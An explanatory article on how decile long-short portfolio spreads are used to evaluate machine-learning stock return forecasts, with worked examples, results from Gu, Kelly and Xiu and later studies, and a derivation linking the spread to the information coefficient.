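# Decile long-short portfolios as a test of machine-learning stock return forecasts

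## How does a decile sort turn return forecasts into one number?

A decile long-short portfolio holds the tenth of stocks that score highest on some measure and bets against the tenth that score lowest. Financial economists use it mainly to test whether the score helps predict returns. If it does, the top tenth should later earn more than the bottom tenth. The gap between their average returns is the decile spread. The score can be a simple measure, such as company size, or a forecast from a machine-learning model. Researchers often rank competing models by their decile spreads.

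The spread is cross-sectional, meaning that it compares stocks with each other at one date. It does not test whether a model can predict a rise or fall in the whole market. If every stock's return were five percentage points higher, the spread would be the same.

### What the model forecasts

The models usually forecast each stock's excess return over the next month, which is its return, including dividends, minus the return on a short-term government bill. The inputs are facts about each company that were available to investors by the end of the current month, such as its recent returns, trading volume and accounts. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) compares thirteen forecasting models on US stocks. It combines 94 characteristics per company with economy-wide series and industry markers, for 920 inputs in all. Its sample includes more than 6,200 stocks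 in an average month.

A flexible model with 920 inputs can fit chance patterns in past returns almost perfectly and still be useless for forecasting the next month. Researchers therefore test forecasts out of sample, using only months that played no part in building the model. Gu and colleagues split sixty years of data chronologically. They estimated the models on 1957 to 1974, used 1975 to 1986 to choose settings such as each model's complexity, and kept 1987 to 2016 for the test. They re-estimated the models each year with one more year of data.

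Companies publish their accounts months after the period the accounts describe, so Gu and colleagues wait at least six months before using annual figures in a forecast, and at least four months before using quarterly figures. Without that delay, the forecasts would use numbers investors had not yet seen. Trading signals should also be chosen without data from the test period. In *Beyond Prompting*, Huang and Fan (2026) had an AI agent invent and screen signals. They selected signals using only data up to December 2020 and tested them on data from 2021 to 2024.

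### From forecasts to a portfolio

The procedure repeats every month:

1. At the end of the month, compute a forecast for every stock.
2. Rank the stocks by forecast.
3. Find the nine breakpoints, the forecast values that separate one tenth of the ranking from the next.
4. Put each stock into its group, from group 1 (lowest forecasts) to group 10 (highest).
5. Decide how much each stock counts within its group.
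6. Buy group 10 and sell group 1 short, with the same amount of money on each side.
7. Hold both positions for a month, record the difference between their returns, and start again with new forecasts.

To sell short is to borrow shares, sell them, and buy them back later to return them, which makes money if the price falls. On paper the short sale pays for the purchase, so the investor puts up no money. Researchers call group 10 the long leg and group 1 the short leg. If $R_{10,t}$ and $R_{1,t}$ are the two groups' returns in month $t$, the average decile spread over $T$ months is

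$$\bar S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R_{10,t}-R_{1,t}\right).$$

The bill rate sits in both returns and cancels, so it makes no difference whether the returns are excess returns or not.

Steps 3 and 5 leave the researcher a choice. Breakpoints can come from all stocks, in which case every group holds the same number, or only from those on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), whose companies tend to be larger. With NYSE breakpoints the groups can differ a great deal in how many stocks they hold. As for weights, an equal-weighted group return is the plain average of its members' returns. A value-weighted return counts each stock in proportion to its market value $m_i$, the share price times the number of shares:

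$$R^{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad R^{\text{value}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i r_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

*Size Sorts*, a chapter of an online finance textbook, notes that equal weights drift as soon as prices move, so a manager has to trade every month to restore them, while value weights adjust automatically. The chapter argues that no combination of these choices is the correct one, though they can change the result considerably.

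The sort uses only the order of the forecasts, not their size. Doubling every forecast, or adding two points to each, leaves the same stocks in every group. A model can therefore be badly wrong about magnitudes without any effect on its spread. In the test by Gu and colleagues, a method called partial least squares forecast a gap of 3.09% a month between the extreme groups, and the actual gap was 1.02%. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, forecast a gap of only 0.83%, and the actual gap was 1.62%. The random forest has the larger decile spread, although the gap it forecast was far too small.

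### Thirty stocks, one month

This example uses thirty invented stocks, ranked from the highest forecast (stock 1) to the lowest (stock 30), so each decile holds three. The table gives the returns that followed, with equal weights in each group.

| Group | Stocks, by forecast rank | Excess returns in the next month (%) | Group average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 9, −4, 7 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, −6, 6 | 1.0 |
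| 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 5, −2, 3 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 10, 11, 12 | −1, 4, 6 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 13, 14, 15 | −3, 2, −2 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 16, 17, 18 | 5, −5, 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 19, 20, 21 | 0, 3, 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 22, 23, 24 | 4, −5, 1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 25, 26, 27 | 8, −7, 2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 28, 29, 30 | −12, 3, −6 | −5.0 |

The decile spread is 4.0 − (−5.0) = 9.0%. The quintile spread compares the top and bottom fifths, six stocks each. Stocks 1 to 6 average 2.5% and stocks 25 to 30 average −2.0%, so the spread is 4.5%. The tertile spread compares the top and bottom thirds. Stocks 1 to 10 average 2.0% and stocks 21 to 30 average −1.0%, so the spread is 3.0%. The decile spread is three times the tertile spread, even though both use the same ranking and the same month of returns. They differ only in the cutoff, which is the share of stocks in each extreme group (10%, 20% or 33%).

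The choice of weights can matter as much. Suppose stock 2 is worth $8 billion and stocks 1 and 3 are worth $1 billion each. The value-weighted return of group 10 is then (1 × 9 − 8 × 4 + 1 × 7) / 10 = −1.6%, because the one large company fell. If stock 29 is worth $6 billion and the other two stocks in group 1 are worth $2 billion each, group 1 returns −1.8%, and the decile spread shrinks from 9.0% to 0.2%. In real tests, groups hold hundreds of stocks and the data cover hundreds of months, so a single company rarely has this much influence.

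### The measures reported beside the spread

An average spread of 1% a month is worth more if it arrives steadily than if it comes with wild swings. Volatility, the standard deviation of returns, measures the swings, and the Sharpe ratio divides the average excess return by it. William Sharpe, the economist behind the ratio, describes it on his page *Articles and Papers* as return per unit of risk. For a long-short portfolio measured monthly, the annual figure is

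$$SR = \sqrt{12}\,\frac{\bar S}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the volatility of the monthly spread. The square root appears because over a year the average return grows twelvefold, while volatility grows only by $\sqrt{12}$ if the months are unrelated. The best value-weighted strategy in the test by Gu and colleagues averaged 2.26% a month with a volatility of 5.80%. That is 0.39 a month, or 1.35 a year. Huang and Fan, who work with daily returns, multiply by $\sqrt{252}$, after the number of trading days in a year.

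A spread can also be high simply because the long leg is full of stocks of a kind that economists already know to earn more, such as cheap companies or recent winners. Alpha is the average return left over once a regression has accounted for that:

$$S_t = \alpha + \beta_1 F_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_K F_{K,t} + e_t.$$

Each factor $F_k$ is the return on a standard portfolio, such as the return on small companies minus the return on large ones. Gu and colleagues used six factors: the market, size, value (cheap minus expensive companies), profitability, investment and momentum (past winners minus past losers).

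Turnover measures how much trading the strategy needs. If $w_{i,t}$ is the weight of stock $i$, their formula is

$$\text{Turnover} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i\left|\,w_{i,t+1}-\frac{w_{i,t}(1+r_{i,t+1})}{\sum_j w_{j,t}(1+r_{j,t+1})}\right|.$$

The fraction is the weight the stock would have drifted to with no trading, so the formula counts only purchases and sales. A decile spread on company size turns over 22.9% a month, since companies seldom change size quickly, while one on last month's return turns over 172.6%.

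Two other measures use every stock and need no portfolio. The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation across stocks between forecasts and the returns that followed, averaged over time. The rank IC uses only the two orderings. If $p_i$ is a stock's place in the order of forecasts and $q_i$ its place in the order of returns, both counted from the top, the rank IC for one month is

$$\frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2\,\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}}.$$

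It is 0.32 for the thirty invented stocks. Huang and Fan prefer the rank version because it directly measures how well the forecasts order stocks and depends less on the scale of the forecasts.

The out-of-sample R² is the share of squared returns that the forecasts explain in the test period. With $\hat r_{i,t+1}$ as the forecast,

$$R^2_{\text{oos}} = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,t}\left(r_{i,t+1}-\hat r_{i,t+1}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,t} r_{i,t+1}^2}.$$

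Out-of-sample R² penalizes errors in the size of forecasts, which a decile sort ignores if the ranking of stocks is unchanged. The denominator of R² is the sum of squared returns, so the benchmark is a forecast of zero for every stock. Gu and colleagues chose this benchmark because a stock's own past average return is so noisy that using it instead raises every model's monthly R² by about three percentage points. Against zero, even their neural networks and tree models explained no more than 0.40% of squared monthly returns, because most of what moves a single stock in a month is news that nobody could have forecast.

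A microcap is a very small company, usually one whose market value is below the 20th percentile of NYSE companies. Microcaps are numerous but make up little of the market's total value, so many researchers report results with and without them.

### Where the method comes from

Economists sorted stocks by a single characteristic decades before anyone sorted them by a model's output. *Characteristic-Sorted Portfolios* (Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues, 2018) traces the practice in stock returns back to papers such as Basu (1977) and Banz (1981). Banz showed that the stocks of small companies had earned higher returns than the standard theory of the time could explain. In that theory, a stock's expected return depends only on its beta, its sensitivity to movements of the whole market.

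Fama and French (1992) did the most to establish the method when they tested the same theory in *The Cross-Section of Expected Stock Returns*. They sorted US stocks by market value every June and followed the groups for the next twelve months, from July 1963 to December 1990. They took their breakpoints from NYSE stocks alone. Data for NASDAQ, which has many small companies, begin in 1973, and breakpoints from all exchanges would have left most groups with only small stocks after that date. They formed twelve groups, the middle eight tenths plus the two extreme tenths cut in half, and weighted stocks equally. Average returns fell from 1.64% a month for the smallest companies to 0.90% for the largest. When they sorted on beta instead, the two extreme groups earned almost the same, 1.20% and 1.18%, so beta by itself seemed unrelated to average returns.

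A sort was well suited to this because it does not assume a straight-line relationship. Cattaneo and colleagues write the return of stock $i$ as $R_{it}=\mu(z_{it})+\varepsilon_{it}$, where $z$ is the characteristic, $\mu$ an unknown curve and $\varepsilon$ noise. The average return of each group estimates the height of the curve over that group's range of $z$, so ten groups approximate the curve in ten steps. The decile spread is the average return of the top group minus that of the bottom group. By their account it is by far the most common quantity of interest in this literature, and researchers informally treat it as a test of whether returns rise steadily with the characteristic.

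A year after Fama and French, Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) turned the sort into a trading strategy in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*. They ranked NYSE and American Stock Exchange stocks by their returns over the past three to twelve months, divided them into ten equal-weighted groups, bought the group with the highest returns and sold short the group with the lowest. Among the versions that bought immediately after ranking, the most profitable ranked stocks on twelve months of returns and held them for three, earning 1.31% a month between 1965 and 1989.

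None of these papers derives the choice of ten groups. The economist John Cochrane wrote in 2011 that "following Fama and French, a standard methodology has developed", and Cattaneo and colleagues quote him as evidence that researchers pick ten groups by custom, whatever their data look like. French's online library sorts stocks by size into fifths and into a 30%, 40% and 30% split as well as into tenths, and Fama and French's *Detail for Portfolios Formed on Size* dates these portfolios back to July 1926.

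A return forecast, like a characteristic, is one number for each stock at each date, so stocks can be sorted on it in the same way. *On the Cross Section of Conditionally Expected Stock Returns*, a 2003 Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper, used economy-wide variables to forecast individual stocks out of sample, sorted the stocks into ten portfolios on the forecasts, and found a return gap of 4.8% a year between the top and bottom portfolios. Lewellen (2015), in *The Cross-section of Expected Stock Returns*, studied forecasts that combine many characteristics through regressions. When Gu and colleagues later brought in neural networks, they only needed to change the column they sorted on.

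## Why are machine-learning forecasts judged by the decile spread?

The best model in the test by Gu and colleagues, a neural network with three layers, explained 0.40% of the squared monthly returns of individual stocks. Forecasters in most fields would discard such a model, but in finance this is a good result, and researchers usually use the decile spread to show that the model is useful.

Investors trade on any pattern they find until little of it remains, so the forecastable part of one stock's return is tiny next to the effect of news. Suppose single-stock returns have a standard deviation of 15% a month and a model explains 0.4% of their variance. If the forecasts are about the right size, their standard deviation is 15% × √0.004, or 0.95 percentage points. A forecast one point above average is nearly useless for any one stock when returns swing by 15 points, but the forecastable part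 can still add up over many stocks.

If stocks are sorted by forecast and the forecasts follow a bell curve, those in the top tenth lie on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and those in the bottom tenth 1.75 below, a gap of about 3.3% a month. Each tenth also holds hundreds of stocks, so much of the news about individual stocks cancels out. Among 620 stocks, unrelated swings of 15% average out to about 0.6%. Real stocks partly rise and fall together, so the spread is far noisier than that, but a gap of a few percent a month shows up clearly over thirty years.

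### Why R² can mislead

Because a decile sort uses only the order of the forecasts, multiplying every forecast by 100 leaves the spread unchanged. R² collapses. If the original forecasts were the right size on average, multiplying them by $c$ gives

$$R^2(c) = c\,(2-c)\,R^2(1).$$

Multiplying the forecasts by $c = 100$ turns an R² of 0.40% into −3,920%. Doubling them brings it to zero, the same R² as forecasting a zero return for every stock.

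Conversely, a model could have a respectable R² without giving an investor any reason to buy one stock rather than another. For example, it could give every stock the same forecast each month, higher before good months for the market and lower before bad ones.

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) also notes that long-short investors care about relative performance. Its two versions of R², one pooled over all months and one averaged month by month, measure errors in the level of returns. The paper therefore adds the information coefficient, which Ambachtsheer proposed in 1974.

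The level of a forecast does matter to an investor deciding how much to hold. Gu and colleagues added up their stock forecasts to forecast the S&P 500 index, and the three-layer network explained 1.80% of the index's monthly variation (its R²). By a formula from Campbell and Thompson, even this small R² is enough to raise the Sharpe ratio of an investor in the index from 0.51 to 0.71.

### The study that set the pattern

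Gu and colleagues gave later researchers a template for these tests. Their data cover nearly 30,000 US stocks over sixty years. They kept stocks that many researchers drop, including those priced below $5 and those of financial companies, partly because some of these stocks belong to the S&P 500.

Two of their thirteen models were ordinary regressions, one using all 920 inputs and the other only three: company size, the ratio of book value to market value, and momentum. Four more were constrained regressions. The elastic net shrinks or drops weak inputs, principal components regression and partial least squares blend the inputs into a few combinations, and the generalized linear model fits a curve to each input. Two models combined many decision trees, which split stocks into groups by yes-or-no questions. The other five were neural networks with one to five hidden layers, each of which recombines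 the output of the layer before.

The regression on all 920 inputs did far worse than a forecast of zero, with an R² of −3.46%. The table shows the other twelve models and their value-weighted decile spreads.

| Model | R² (%) | Average spread (% a month) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Elastic net | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Generalized linear model | 0.19 | 1.06 | 0.76 |
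| Principal components regression | 0.26 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| Partial least squares | 0.27 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 1.62 | 0.98 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Network, 1 layer | 0.33 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| Network, 2 layers | 0.39 | 1.92 | 1.16 |
| Network, 3 layers | 0.40 | 2.12 | 1.20 |
| Network, 4 layers | 0.39 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
| Network, 5 layers | 0.36 | 1.97 | 1.15 |

R² and the decile spread both rank the networks highest, but they differ in the details. Boosted trees have a higher R² than principal components regression but a smaller spread. A statistical test on squared errors found no significant difference between the random forest and any of the networks, although their Sharpe ratios range from 0.98 to 1.35.

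People usually quote the four-layer network's Sharpe ratio of 1.35, more than double the 0.61 of the three-variable regression. But that is the best of twelve results, and nobody could have known in 1987 which model would do best. Gu and colleagues also ran a fairer test. Each year they used the model with the highest R² in the validation years, the period set aside for choosing settings. This rotating strategy had an R² of 0.45%, higher than any single model's, and a Sharpe ratio of 1.23, still twice the regression's.

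For the four-layer network, the forecasts and the returns that followed were, in percent a month:

| Decile | Average forecast | Average realized return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | −0.12 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 9 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| 10 (highest) | 1.89 | 1.75 |
| 10 minus 1 | 2.01 | 2.26 |

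A model that explains 0.39% of the variation in individual stocks' monthly returns predicted the average return of each of the middle eight deciles to within 0.08 percentage points. Its largest error was in the bottom decile, where stocks did much worse than predicted.

The six factors do not account for the spread, since the network's portfolio still had an alpha of 1.76% a month after adjusting for them. With equal weights, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio rises to 2.45, compared with 0.83 for the three-variable regression. It still rises, to 1.69, when microcaps are excluded. Gu and colleagues think equal weights may suit the comparison better because training gives every stock's error equal weight. Value-weighted portfolios are closer to what a large investor could hold.

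### The same test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use these Sharpe ratios to argue about model design. Gu and colleagues found that networks stop improving after three or four layers. Peng and Wang (2026), in *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing*, dispute that conclusion, using US data through 2023. In their networks, shortcuts carry the output of earlier layers forward, so an added layer only has to learn a correction. Deep networks with shortcuts reach a value-weighted Sharpe ratio of 2.07, against 0.89 for deep networks without them. Most of that gap reflects how poorly the ordinary deep networks perform, since shallow networks with shortcuts already reach 1.92. Besides the spread, Peng and Wang examine all ten deciles and every pair of stocks.

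Kim, Jeong and Jang (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns*, also report both kinds of measure. They force a network to pass its information through estimates of what stock analysts think. On US stocks from 1994 to 2023, this network has an R² of 10.46% for annual returns, compared with 7.63% for a standard network. The Sharpe ratio of the long-short portfolio rises from 1.10 to 1.44 as they tighten the constraint.

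The two measures differ most in work on time-series foundation models. These are large models that companies train on huge collections of data series from many fields, in the hope that they can forecast any new series. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) tested them on US stocks from 2001 to 2023. The models forecast each stock's next daily return using only its past daily returns, and the researchers formed new decile portfolios every day.

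They report half the difference between the two groups, as if the investor put 50 cents into each side. Doubling their returns makes them comparable with the spreads above. Their Sharpe ratios are already comparable, because halving a return also halves its volatility.

The main comparison model is CatBoost, a program that builds boosted decision trees. Chronos comes from Amazon and TimesFM from Google. The table gives results for models that were given the last 512 trading days of data. Returns are per year, before trading costs.

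| Model | R² (%) | Return, equal-weighted (%) | Sharpe ratio, equal-weighted | Sharpe ratio, value-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03 | 46.98 | 6.39 | 0.32 |
| Chronos, large, as published | −1.37 | 20.17 | 2.92 | 0.29 |
| Chronos, large, further trained on stock returns | −1.89 | −0.94 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Chronos, small, trained only on stock returns | −0.59 | 36.84 | 5.42 | 1.04 |
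| TimesFM, small, trained only on stock returns | −14.75 | 30.12 | 3.61 | 0.51 |

Every R² is negative, so by that measure forecasting zero every day would be better. Yet four of the five rankings made money on paper. The small TimesFM has a much worse R² than the published Chronos but a higher Sharpe ratio. Toto, another model used as published, has an R² of −110.78% but an equal-weighted Sharpe ratio of 6.10, almost as high as CatBoost's. The sizes of its forecasts were far off, but they still put stocks in a useful order. Some of its training data may overlap with the test years, as Rahimikia and colleagues warn about published models in general.

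A forecast's R² can also improve while the portfolio gets worse. When the large Chronos model was given 252 days of returns, extra training on stock data raised its R² from −2.49% to −1.85% but lowered the portfolio's Sharpe ratio from 1.30 to 0.07.

A strongly negative Sharpe ratio can also be informative. With only five days of input, the published Chronos model had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99, which means that it consistently ranked stocks backwards. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that the model extends recent price moves, whereas daily returns tend to reverse. They did not swap the long and short positions, because an investor would have needed to know the outcome first.

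Rahimikia and colleagues' own results give reasons to be cautious about the high Sharpe ratios. CatBoost's ratio is 12.69 among the smallest quarter of stocks but 0.16 among the largest quarter, and the small Chronos model outperforms it when portfolios are value-weighted. The portfolios also trade every day, and none of the reported strategies makes money under the researchers' harshest cost scenario. They present the results as a comparison between models, which is the safest way to read them.

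### Signals chosen with hindsight

Even when a model is tested out of sample, its forecasts can benefit from hindsight if the researcher chose its inputs after seeing which ones predicted returns. Many of the company characteristics in these tests were not known to predict returns until years after 1987, so an investor in 1987 would have had to pick them out of thousands of candidates.

Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, built candidate signals by applying 76 transformations, such as changes and ratios, to 240 items from company accounts. They gave their models the 18,113 signals that made sense. The models forecast returns for the year ahead. The researchers formed decile portfolios once a year, held them for twelve months, and tested them from 1987 to 2019.

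Boosted trees earned an equal-weighted spread of 0.95% a month, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.02, and a value-weighted spread of 0.40%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.30. In the earlier study by Gu and colleagues, boosted trees earned 2.14% equal-weighted and 0.99% value-weighted. Neural networks also earned less than in that study, with equal-weighted spreads of 0.80% to 1.17% a month, compared with 3.33% for its four-layer network.

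To check whether weak programming explained the gap, Li and colleagues reran their models on published predictors. With the 94 characteristics that Gu and colleagues had used, boosted trees earned 3.57% a month with equal weights, and neural networks earned up to 4.21%. The choice of predictors therefore had a large effect on returns.

It is harder to say how much of the difference is due to hindsight. The 18,113 signals come only from annual accounts, while recent price movements were among the strongest predictors in the earlier study. The rerun also forecast monthly returns rather than annual ones. Li and colleagues tried a second set of inputs that was equally mechanical, the past 120 monthly returns, and got an equal-weighted spread of 1.81% a month, which closes part of the gap.

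They also found that the accounting signals contained more predictive information than the boosted trees extracted. They built a long-short portfolio from each signal, ranked these portfolios every year by their past performance, bought the best tenth and sold the worst tenth. This rule had an equal-weighted Sharpe ratio of 1.60, compared with 1.02 for the boosted trees. So a modest decile spread can result from a poor method of combining signals as well as from poor signals.

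### What the spread does well, and what one number leaves out

The decile spread expresses a forecast's performance as a return that investors can compare with other investments, which makes it more concrete than R². One spread of 2.26% a month had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.51 for the S&P 500 over the same thirty years.

The sort also needs few assumptions. It can be used even when the forecasts are the wrong size, and it does not require estimating how thousands of stocks move together, which an investor would have to do to build the best possible portfolio. Because these models are trained to reduce errors on single stocks, the portfolio tests them on something they were not directly trained for.

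The decile spread can be computed for any model that produces one number per stock, which makes it easy to compare models within one study. Comparisons between studies are unreliable because trading frequency and weighting differ. The 1.35 of Gu and colleagues comes from monthly trading with value weights, the 6.39 of CatBoost from daily trading with equal weights, and the 1.02 of Li and colleagues from yearly trading with equal weights, so these numbers don't show which model forecasts best.

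The more basic objection is that a single number stands in for a whole ranking. In the test by Gu and colleagues, partial least squares and boosted trees have nearly the same value-weighted spread, 1.02% and 0.99% a month. From the lowest decile to the highest, the average monthly returns were:

| Decile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares (%) | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
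| Boosted trees (%) | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.17 |

Partial least squares ranked the stocks well across almost all the deciles, but with boosted trees, the seventh decile earned less than the third. This difference would hardly matter to an investor who held only the top and bottom deciles, but it would matter to one who used the forecasts to choose among all stocks.

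Returns follow a different pattern in the equal-weighted portfolios of Li and colleagues, rising from −0.01% a month in the lowest group to 0.90% in the sixth, then staying between 0.90% and 0.96% up to the top. The spread of 0.95% mostly reflects the model's ability to identify stocks with low returns, since higher forecasts above the middle of the ranking came with almost no extra return.

The data of Gu and colleagues include about 6,200 stocks in an average month, so the decile spread depends on about 1,240 of them, those in the top and bottom deciles. Randomly rearranging the other 5,000 or so among the middle eight deciles would not change the spread.

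## Which part of the ranking does the spread measure?

Writing the spread as a weighted average of returns over the whole ranking shows how much each stock counts.

### The weight on each position

Line the stocks up by forecast and give each one a position $u$ between 0 (lowest forecast) and 1 (highest). Let $m(u)$ be the expected return of the stock at position $u$, and let $p$ be the cutoff. With equal weights inside each group, the expected spread is

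$$S(p)=\int_0^1 w_p(u)\,m(u)\,du,\qquad w_p(u)=\begin{cases}\;\;\,1/p & \text{if } u>1-p\\ -1/p & \text{if } u<p\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

| Spread | Weight on the top group | Weight on the bottom group | Share of stocks with no weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decile | 10 | −10 | 80% |
| Quintile | 5 | −5 | 60% |
| Tertile | 3 | −3 | 33% |

*Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (Zhang, Wang and Cao, 2021) describes a quintile portfolio formed from $N$ stocks, with a share of $5/N$ in each stock it buys, $-5/N$ in each stock it sells, and zero in the middle 60%. Weights are equal within each group, so in a decile portfolio the stock with the highest forecast counts no more than one that barely made the top tenth.

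The thirty invented stocks in the first worked example have a decile spread of 9.0% and a rank IC of 0.32. The spread gives zero weight to the 24 stocks in the middle, so reversing the order of their returns (stock 4 gets the return of stock 27, stock 5 that of stock 26, and so on) leaves it at 9.0%. The same change lowers the rank IC to 0.17.

Although the middle stocks have no weight, differences in return across the middle still add to the spread. If $\bar R_k$ is the average return of group $k$, the spread is the sum of nine steps:

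$$\bar R_{10}-\bar R_1=(\bar R_{10}-\bar R_9)+(\bar R_9-\bar R_8)+\dots+(\bar R_2-\bar R_1).$$

The decile spread measures the total rise in returns from the bottom of the ranking to the top, but not where in the ranking the rise happens. A spread of 1.8 percentage points could come from returns that rise by 0.2 points at each of the nine steps between deciles, or from a rise of 0.9 points at each end, with the eight middle deciles all earning the same return.

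### What the information coefficient counts

The IC is also a weighted average of returns, but with different weights. Take each stock's forecast, subtract the average forecast and divide by the standard deviation of forecasts across stocks. Call the result the stock's score, $x_i$. Do the same to the returns to get $y_i$. The correlation for one month is then

$$IC=\frac1N\sum_i x_i\,y_i.$$

Each stock's return has a weight proportional to its score, so only a stock with an exactly average forecast has no weight. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the weight is 0.25 for a stock at the 60th percentile, 0.84 at the 80th, and 2.33 at the 99th.

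The IC uses every stock in the ranking but gives more weight to those with extreme forecasts. If forecasts are normally distributed and expected returns rise linearly with the forecast, the top and bottom deciles together supply 65% of the IC. The rank IC weights stocks more evenly, and the extreme deciles supply about 57% of it.

Multiplying the IC by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of returns across stocks in that month, gives

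$$IC\times\sigma=\frac1N\sum_i x_i\,r_i,$$

which is the return of a portfolio that holds every stock in proportion to its score. This is true in any month, whatever the returns look like. *Signal Correlation, IC, and PnL Dependence* (2026) traces the link between return, IC and dispersion in a single period to Qian and Hua (2004), and an earlier version, for expected returns, to Grinold.

Two rankings can have the same IC and $\sigma$ but different decile spreads, depending on where in the ranking the returns differ. Calculating the spread from an IC therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the relationship between rank and return.

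### The spread under a normal benchmark

The usual assumption is that forecasts and returns are jointly normal, so both follow bell curves and the average return rises linearly with the forecast. The spread can then be derived in three steps.

First, find the slope of the line. In a regression of $y$ on $x$, where both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the slope equals the correlation. *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models* (2020) starts from this regression and reads the IC as its coefficient. In ordinary units, a stock with score $x$ has an expected return of

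$$E[r\mid x]=\bar r+IC\,\sigma\,x,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average return of all stocks.

Next, find the average score in the top group. Let $z$ be the breakpoint, so that a share $p$ of stocks have scores above $z$, and let $\varphi$ be the height of the standard bell curve. The derivative of $\varphi(x)$ is $-x\varphi(x)$, so

$$E[x\mid x>z]=\frac1p\int_z^\infty x\,\varphi(x)\,dx=\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}.$$

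The curve is symmetric, so the average score in the bottom group is $-\varphi(z)/p$.

Finally, put both averages into the line and subtract. The average return $\bar r$ cancels, which leaves

$$S(p)=2\times IC\times\sigma\times\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}.$$

The table shows this calculation for a model with an IC of 0.04, in a market where monthly returns have a standard deviation of 15% across stocks. Multiplying the IC by the standard deviation gives 0.6%.

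| Cutoff | Breakpoint $z$ | Average score of the top group | Spread as a multiple of $IC\times\sigma$ | Spread (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 3.51 | 2.11 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.40 | 2.80 | 1.68 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 1.16 | 2.32 | 1.39 |
| 33% | 0.43 | 1.09 | 2.18 | 1.31 |

All four spreads come from the same model. When only the cutoff differs, a spread of 2.11% does not mean a better model than a spread of 1.31%.

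The earlier estimate of a 3.3% gap, for a model that explains 0.4% of the variance, comes from the same formula with an IC of 0.063, the square root of 0.004.

Zhang and colleagues derive the quintile case and also get 2.8. They divide each stock's return by its volatility, so the average volatility of the individual stocks replaces $\sigma$. In 1,000 simulations of 5,000 stocks over 600 periods, the quintile portfolio's average return divided by its volatility was between 0.948 and 0.952, compared with 0.948 from their formulas. The simulations used the same assumptions as the formulas, so the match confirms the algebra but does not show that real stocks behave this way.

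The benchmark doesn't require returns or forecasts to be normally distributed. The spread is a difference between averages, so individual returns can be skewed to any degree as long as the average return rises linearly with the score. Sorting uses only the order of the forecasts, so a researcher can replace them with normally distributed values in the same order without moving any stock to another group.

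The key assumption is therefore the straight line, which can fail in several ways. A model may identify a few stocks that will do very badly but rank the rest no better than chance. Stocks with extreme forecasts may also be more volatile, so the same skill would produce larger return differences at the ends of the ranking. IC and $\sigma$ also change from month to month, and the long-run spread depends on the average of their product. A model that ranks stocks best when returns are widely dispersed will therefore have a larger spread than its average IC implies.

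### A ratio that shows where the spread comes from

Under the benchmark, the ratio of two spreads depends only on their cutoffs, because the IC and $\sigma$ cancel. The quintile spread should be 0.80 times the decile spread (2.80/3.51). If the ratio is far from 0.80, returns do not rise with the forecasts as the benchmark assumes.

If every decile holds the same number of stocks and all stocks count equally, the quintile spread is the average of two gaps, the one between deciles 10 and 1 and the one between deciles 9 and 2. So

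$$\frac{\text{quintile spread}}{\text{decile spread}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\bar R_9-\bar R_2}{\bar R_{10}-\bar R_1}\right).$$

If only deciles 1 and 10 differ from the rest, deciles 9 and 2 earn the same return and the ratio is 0.50. A ratio below 0.50 means that decile 9 earned less than decile 2, so the forecasts ranked those two deciles in the wrong order. The table gives the ratios for four patterns.

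| How returns vary with the forecast | Quintile / decile | Tertile / decile |
|---|---|---|
| Only the extreme deciles differ from the rest | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Normal benchmark | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Returns rise by the same amount at every position | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| The top half earns one return, the bottom half another | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ratios require only the ten decile averages, which many papers publish. Ten deciles cannot be split into exact thirds, so the nearest substitute for the tertile spread is the average of the top three deciles minus the average of the bottom three. The benchmark ratio for this substitute is 0.66, and the ratio would be 0.33 if only the extreme deciles differed.

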